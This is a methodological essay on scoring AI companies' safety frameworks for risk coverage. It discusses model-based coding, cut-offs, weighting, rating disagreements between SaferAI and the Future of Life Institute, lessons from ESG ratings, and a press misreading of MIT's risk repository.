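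A model from a different company is a better second coder, but it may give much higher or lower scores than the first. *Structural Quality Gaps* had three models score the same 34 files. Gemini's scores averaged 3.68, Claude's 2.51 and Codex's 2.24. All three gave their highest and lowest scores to the same principles, but they differed in how much credit they gave for partial compliance. An analyst who coded last year's frameworks with Codex and this year's with Gemini could report a 64% improvement even if the documents hadn't changed.

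The exact version of the model is part of the codebook, along with the prompt and the settings. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so an analyst may not be able to repeat a study with the same one. The safest preparation is to keep a set of hand-coded cells and test each new model on them. Before publishing a trend, the analyst should also recode the old documents with the new model.

The companies whose frameworks are being assessed also make the models that code them, which poses a further difficulty. The two MIT projects, for example, used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing in these studies shows that a model favours its maker, but an analyst could easily test for this by removing company and product names from the text and checking whether any codes change. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* similarly removed identities from the text before its second round of coding.

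## From coded cells to a headline figure

Once people or language models have coded every cell, the analyst has to reduce the grid to a number that others can quote. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two frameworks.

### Mentions, full treatment and the mean

Suppose a reference list has 10 risks. Framework A mentions eight of them and treats two of those fully, with a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard. Framework B treats four fully and doesn't mention the other six. On a scale from 0 to 4, full treatment scores 4 and a bare mention scores 1.

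| Rule | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risks mentioned | 80% | 40% |
| Share of risks treated fully | 20% | 40% |
| Mean score, as a share of the maximum | 35% | 40% |

The first two rules count the cells above a cut-off. The result is easy to understand, but it leaves out every difference between cells on the same side of the cut-off. The mean uses all the codes. Framework A gets 2 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 14 points out of 40, and B gets 16.

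The mean also has a weakness, because it treats codes as quantities. On this scale a bare mention counts as a quarter of full treatment only because of the number of steps, and nobody has measured that share. If a mention counts as a share *v* of full treatment, A's mean is (2 + 6*v*)/10 and B's is 4/10, so A leads whenever *v* is more than a third. On a scale with only "none", "partial" and "full", a mention counts as half and A leads by 50% to 40%. On a scale from 0 to 3 they tie at 40%. With SaferAI's 10% for a bare acknowledgement, B leads by 40% to 26%. An analyst who adds a step to the scale to help the coders may therefore change whether A or B leads without noticing.

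### Weights for severity

A severity-weighted mean gives more influence to the risks that could do the most harm. If $s_j$ is a framework's score for risk *j*, from 0 to 1, and $w_j$ is the weight of that risk, then

$$\text{weighted mean} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose framework A treats risks 1 and 2 fully and mentions risks 3 to 8, while framework B treats risks 1, 3, 4 and 5 fully.

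| Weights | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| All risks equal | 35% | 40% |
| Risks 1 and 2 count three times | 54% | 43% |
| Risks 3 and 4 count three times | 32% | 57% |

If risks 1 and 2 are the most severe, A takes the lead, and would with any weight above 1.5. If risks 3 and 4 are the most severe, B's lead grows from 5 points to 25. Both results are correct for their weights, so the analyst needs a source for the weights, such as the Delphi ratings of severity that the MIT group collected. The analyst should also fix the weights before seeing the codes. Otherwise the analyst could easily, even in good faith, choose weights that produce the expected ranking.

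### The union and the average framework

The three rules above apply to one framework at a time. To describe the whole industry, an analyst can average the frameworks' coverage or take their union, which counts a risk as covered if at least one framework covers it. Frameworks A and B fully treat 30% of the risks on average, but together they fully treat five of the 10, or 50%.

The gap between the average and the union depends on how much the frameworks overlap. If 12 frameworks each covered the same 4 risks out of 24, the average and the union would both be 17%. If each covered 4 risks chosen at random, the average would still be 17%, but the union would be about 89%. The union also can't fall when an analyst adds another framework, so a study of 20 developers will tend to report a higher union than a study of 10.

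SaferAI's peer ceiling of 54% is a graded version of the union, and the median of 18% describes the typical framework. Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling to argue that companies could score three times the median by copying what their peers already do. This is a good use of the ceiling, because a practice one company has adopted is hard to dismiss as impossible. But the ceiling takes the best score on each criterion, so it is sensitive to generous coding. Suppose all 12 companies deserved the same score on a criterion and the coders overrated each company one time in ten, independently of the others. The ceiling would then be too high on 72% of such criteria.

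The union is the right figure for finding out whether anyone has worked out how to handle a risk. It is a poor measure of protection, because one developer's safeguards do not apply to another developer's model.

### Twenty-one instruments and three cut-offs

A matrix published in April 2026 shows the same effects on real documents. A single analyst scored 21 AI governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several developers' frameworks, on 29 risks in eight categories. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

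| Score | Meaning | Share of category-level cells | Share at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 58% | 100% |
| 1 | Mentioned | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | Specific provisions | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | Provisions with enforcement | 2% | 2% |

Coverage is therefore 42%, 12% or 2%, depending on the cut-off. All three figures could appear in a headline about the same matrix.

These shares come from 168 cells, one for each instrument and category. The matrix's best-known figure, a mean of 0.64 out of 3, comes from the 609 cells for individual risks. The two levels aren't interchangeable, so it would be a mistake to say that 58% of the 609 cells are empty. A category average is usually a fraction, so the analyst must have converted it to a whole number before sorting the cells, which loses some information. If an instrument mentions one risk out of four in a category, its average is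 0.25, which would round to "not addressed". The 42% may therefore leave out some categories that an instrument does mention. The published shares imply a mean of 0.56, while the eight category averages have a mean of 0.63, which suggests that the conversion lowered the scores.

Changing the severity weights affects the total much less than changing the cut-off does. Tripling the weight of the three categories on alignment, security and long-term risks raises the mean from 0.63 to 0.71. Tripling the weight of the economic, social and infrastructure categories instead lowers it to 0.52. The mean therefore ranges from 17% to 24% of the maximum.

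The average is also hard to interpret because instruments of different kinds can apply to the same developer. In the alignment and control category, the EU AI Act scores 1.3 and Anthropic's policy scores 2.3. Anthropic is subject to both when it sells in Europe, so neither the average of those two scores nor the average of all 21 instruments describes its obligations. Adding another declaration of principles to the matrix would probably lower the average without removing any protection.

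The analyst writes that no company's policy scored 3 on any individual risk in the matrix, but this contradicts the reported average of 2.3, because a policy whose scores never exceed 2 can't average more than 2. Readers would not have seen the contradiction if the analyst had published only a total. Because the matrix is public, with the scores and the excerpts behind them, they can check which statement is wrong.

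### Three ratings of the same companies

Ratings of whole companies disagree for similar reasons. Five developers appear in both SaferAI's study and the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, which converts letter grades to numbers from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | SaferAI total | Institute's overall score | Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
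| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) | C |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) | D |

The overall rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, where SaferAI scores Meta one point higher. AI Lab Watch agrees with the Institute on this pair.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in scope. They read only frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. The other two ratings also cover safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

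That explanation is probably right for the overall scores, but the last column of the table suggests it is incomplete. For the grade on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own panel did the grading. The scope was therefore roughly the same, and the panel still placed Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

Three other differences could account for this. The panel may have judged the same passages differently. The panel also had evidence up to June 2026, by which time Google DeepMind had a newer framework. The Institute set no fixed weights within a domain, while SaferAI gives each of its four groups of criteria a quarter of the total. On SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind is 7 points ahead of Meta on risk treatment but behind on the other three groups. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of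 a quarter, Google DeepMind would lead Meta overall.

The Institute's overall score is the plain average of six domain scores, which gives indicators weights that nobody chose directly. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has 10. If reviewers treat all indicators within a domain equally, each safety frameworks indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator. The overall score is then converted to a letter grade using cut-offs. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the usual boundary for a C+.

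AI Lab Watch is more openly personal. Stein-Perlman (2025), who built it, weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much it reveals about a company. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. When he announced the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question for any of these ratings. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its age may also explain part of its disagreement with the 2026 index.

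A percentage can only be understood alongside its rubric. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' public conduct against eight voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average company scored 52%. SaferAI gave OpenAI 33%, but the two scores don't conflict, because SaferAI's ideal is a much higher standard than a short list of pledges.

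### Separating scope, measurement and weight

Researchers in finance have studied this kind of disagreement with far more data. Investors use ESG ratings to compare companies' environmental, social and governance records, but rating agencies often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

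"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, distinguishes three sources of disagreement between rating agencies. Scope divergence arises when agencies rate different topics, measurement divergence when they assess the same topic differently, and weight divergence when they disagree about how much each topic matters. The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and gave every company a score in each. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings, and used the results to calculate how much each source contributed to the disagreement. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

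An analyst with two ratings of one framework can do a simpler version by hand. For risks on both lists, let $\Delta s_j$ and $\Delta w_j$ be the differences between the raters' scores and between their weights, and let $\bar{s}_j$ and $\bar{w}_j$ be the averages. If each rater's weights add up to 1, then

$$\text{difference in totals} = \text{scope} + \sum_j \bar{w}_j\,\Delta s_j + \sum_j \bar{s}_j\,\Delta w_j$$

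The first sum is the measurement part and the second is the weight part. Scope is the points that the first rater awards for risks on its list alone, minus the points that the second awards for risks on its own list alone. Here is an invented case:

| Risk | First rater: weight, score | Second rater: weight, score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0.25, full | 0.40, full |
| Cyber offence | 0.25, full | 0.20, half |
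| Loss of control | 0.25, half | 0.20, none |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.25, full | Not on the list |
| Unlawful discrimination | Not on the list | 0.20, none |

The first rater's total is 87.5% and the second's is 50%, a difference of 37.5 points. Scope adds 25 points to the difference and measurement adds 22.5. Weights reduce it by 10, because the second rater gives more weight to CBRN, which both raters consider fully covered. If the raters agreed on weights and changed nothing else, their totals could move further apart.

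The finance results suggest that analysts of safety frameworks should spend more time on how they read documents than on fine-tuning weights. Agencies disagreed even on simple facts. Their scores for whether a company separates the roles of chief executive and chairperson had an average correlation of only 0.59, although anyone can check this in public records. One pair's scores on lobbying were negatively correlated. The 56%, 38% and 6% are averages, and individual pairs of agencies differ widely. For KLD and MSCI, scope accounted for 81%. The AI ratings have only five developers in common, too few for a similar statistical estimate. Weights can also matter more when two totals are nearly equal, as they are for Meta and Google DeepMind.

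Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A coder who admires a developer could do the same with its framework. Coders can guard against this by working through one risk at a time across all the frameworks, so that they compare passages on the same subject before they form an overall view of a company.

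A single official method would make the totals agree, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one for ESG ratings. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research on better ones. The concern about manipulation also applies to AI safety frameworks, since a developer can add a sentence about each risk on a standard list more easily than it can build safeguards. It seems better to let methods differ and require each analyst to publish enough detail for others to trace the differences.

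### How a third of a list became a charge against companies

A figure can also change its meaning after publication. When MIT released its AI Risk Repository in August 2024, FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that "companies on average are overlooking nearly two-thirds" of the risk subdomains, a finding that does not appear in the MIT paper.

Slattery and colleagues coded 43 documents that classify AI risks: 17 journal articles, 16 preprints, six conference papers and four other reports. Most of the corresponding authors worked at universities, and 11 worked in industry. The average document mentioned 34% of the subdomains. The paper's introduction cites early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of plans that may not address a comprehensive set of risks, but the paper doesn't measure their coverage.

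The word "framework" probably caused the confusion. MIT's news release called the source documents "AI risk frameworks", meaning classifications of risk, but a business reader could easily take the term to mean company policies. ITPro called them "adoption frameworks" for the safe use of AI, though the same article said the researchers would examine documents from developers and other companies later. FM magazine's text also attributes the 34% to "the average AI risk framework", so the mistake is in how the article's opening line interprets the figure.

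Describing an omitted risk as "overlooked" is a second mistake. A paper on language models may leave out a risk because it falls outside the paper's subject.

The paper gives the average as "7 out of 23 (34%)", but 7 out of 23 is 30%. A table in the paper lists the share of documents that cover each subdomain. The 23 shares add up to 774%, so the average document covers 7.74 subdomains, which is 34% of 23. The percentage is therefore right, and the 7 should have been an 8.

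The same table gives a very different result for the seven broad domains. Their shares add up to 441%, so the average document covers 4.4 of them, or 63%. A reporter using that figure could have written that the documents overlook only about a third of the risks. Together, the documents cover all the subdomains, as they must, because the team built the list from those documents.

When the MIT group did examine companies, Saeri and colleagues found that the 100 largest listed ones acknowledged only 12% of the risks on average. FM magazine was therefore wrong about what the researchers had measured, and its error may have made companies look better than they are.

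### Testing how far the result moves

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result under other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion still holds. The analyst should list the choices before looking at the results, then change them one at a time and then together. For frameworks A and B, the choices that matter most are the value given to a bare mention and the weights. The table gives A's score first and B's second.

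| Value of a mention | Equal weights | Risks 1 and 2 tripled | Risks 3 and 4 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20%, 40% | 43%, 43% | 14%, 57% |
| A quarter | 35%, 40% | 54%, 43% | 32%, 57% |
| Half | 50%, 40% | 64%, 43% | 50%, 57% |
| The same as full treatment | 80%, 40% | 86%, 43% | 86%, 57% |

A leads in six cases and B in five, with one tie, so neither framework leads under every method. The order depends on how much credit a mention gets and which risks are considered worst. An analyst shouldn't read six cases out of twelve as a 50% chance that A is better, because the count depends on which rows and columns the table includes.

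The list itself needs a similar test, in which the analyst removes one risk at a time. With equal weights and a mention worth a quarter, B keeps its lead after the removal of any one of seven risks. Removing risk 3, 4 or 5, however, puts A ahead by 36% to 33%.

The table below applies the same test to real frameworks, using SaferAI's published scores. It leaves out each of the four groups of criteria in turn and averages the other three.

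| Group left out | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Risk identification | 37% | 34% | 27% | 21% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 35% | 26% | 19% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 32% | 32% | 24% | 22% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 29% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 23% |

Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead of the other three in every row, so that finding is fairly secure. Their order is not secure, because OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic when governance is left out. In that same row, G42 drops from third of these five to last. This doesn't mean that counting governance is wrong, but anyone who quotes G42's third place should know that it depends on including governance.

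A more demanding test is to recode the documents on a second reference list. Berg and colleagues did the equivalent by re-sorting all their indicators into 26 categories drawn up by a standards body. They also repeated the analysis for another year and with a different statistical method, and their main results held each time. An analyst could code safety frameworks against both the Repository's subdomains and the European Code's four specified systemic risks, then report which conclusions hold on both lists.

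### What a coverage study should publish

The tests above are possible only when a study publishes more than its totals. A reader needs at least the following:

- the reference list, with its version and the reason for choosing it;
- the title, version and date of every document, with a saved copy;
- the codebook, including the cut-off for "covered" and the rule for absences;
- the complete grid, with the passage that supports each filled cell;
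- the codes from before any discussion between coders, and the rule for settling disagreements;
- the formula and the weights, together with the unweighted result;
- the main figure at two or more cut-offs, and the range from the sensitivity analysis;
- any part that the analysts played in writing the documents they assess.

Existing studies meet some of these requirements. SaferAI, for instance, publishes its weights and the reasons for its scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential. Since not every reviewer graded every domain, readers can't tell whether a C means the panel agreed on a C or was split between B and D.

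Changes to the codebook need particular care in a study that appears every year. The mean score in the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell by 17 points to 41, but the researchers had also added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Some companies may well have become less open, but the mean can't show how much of the drop was due to that. As with a new version of a reference list, the remedy is to score the same companies on both the old and new indicators.

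The sentence that states the result deserves as much care as the table behind it, because more people will see it. It should name the documents, the list of risks and the rule for counting a risk as "covered". MIT's result could have read, "The average published classification of AI risks mentions 34% of the 23 subdomains that we derived from all of them." That is clumsy, but a reporter would have had trouble turning it into a claim about companies.
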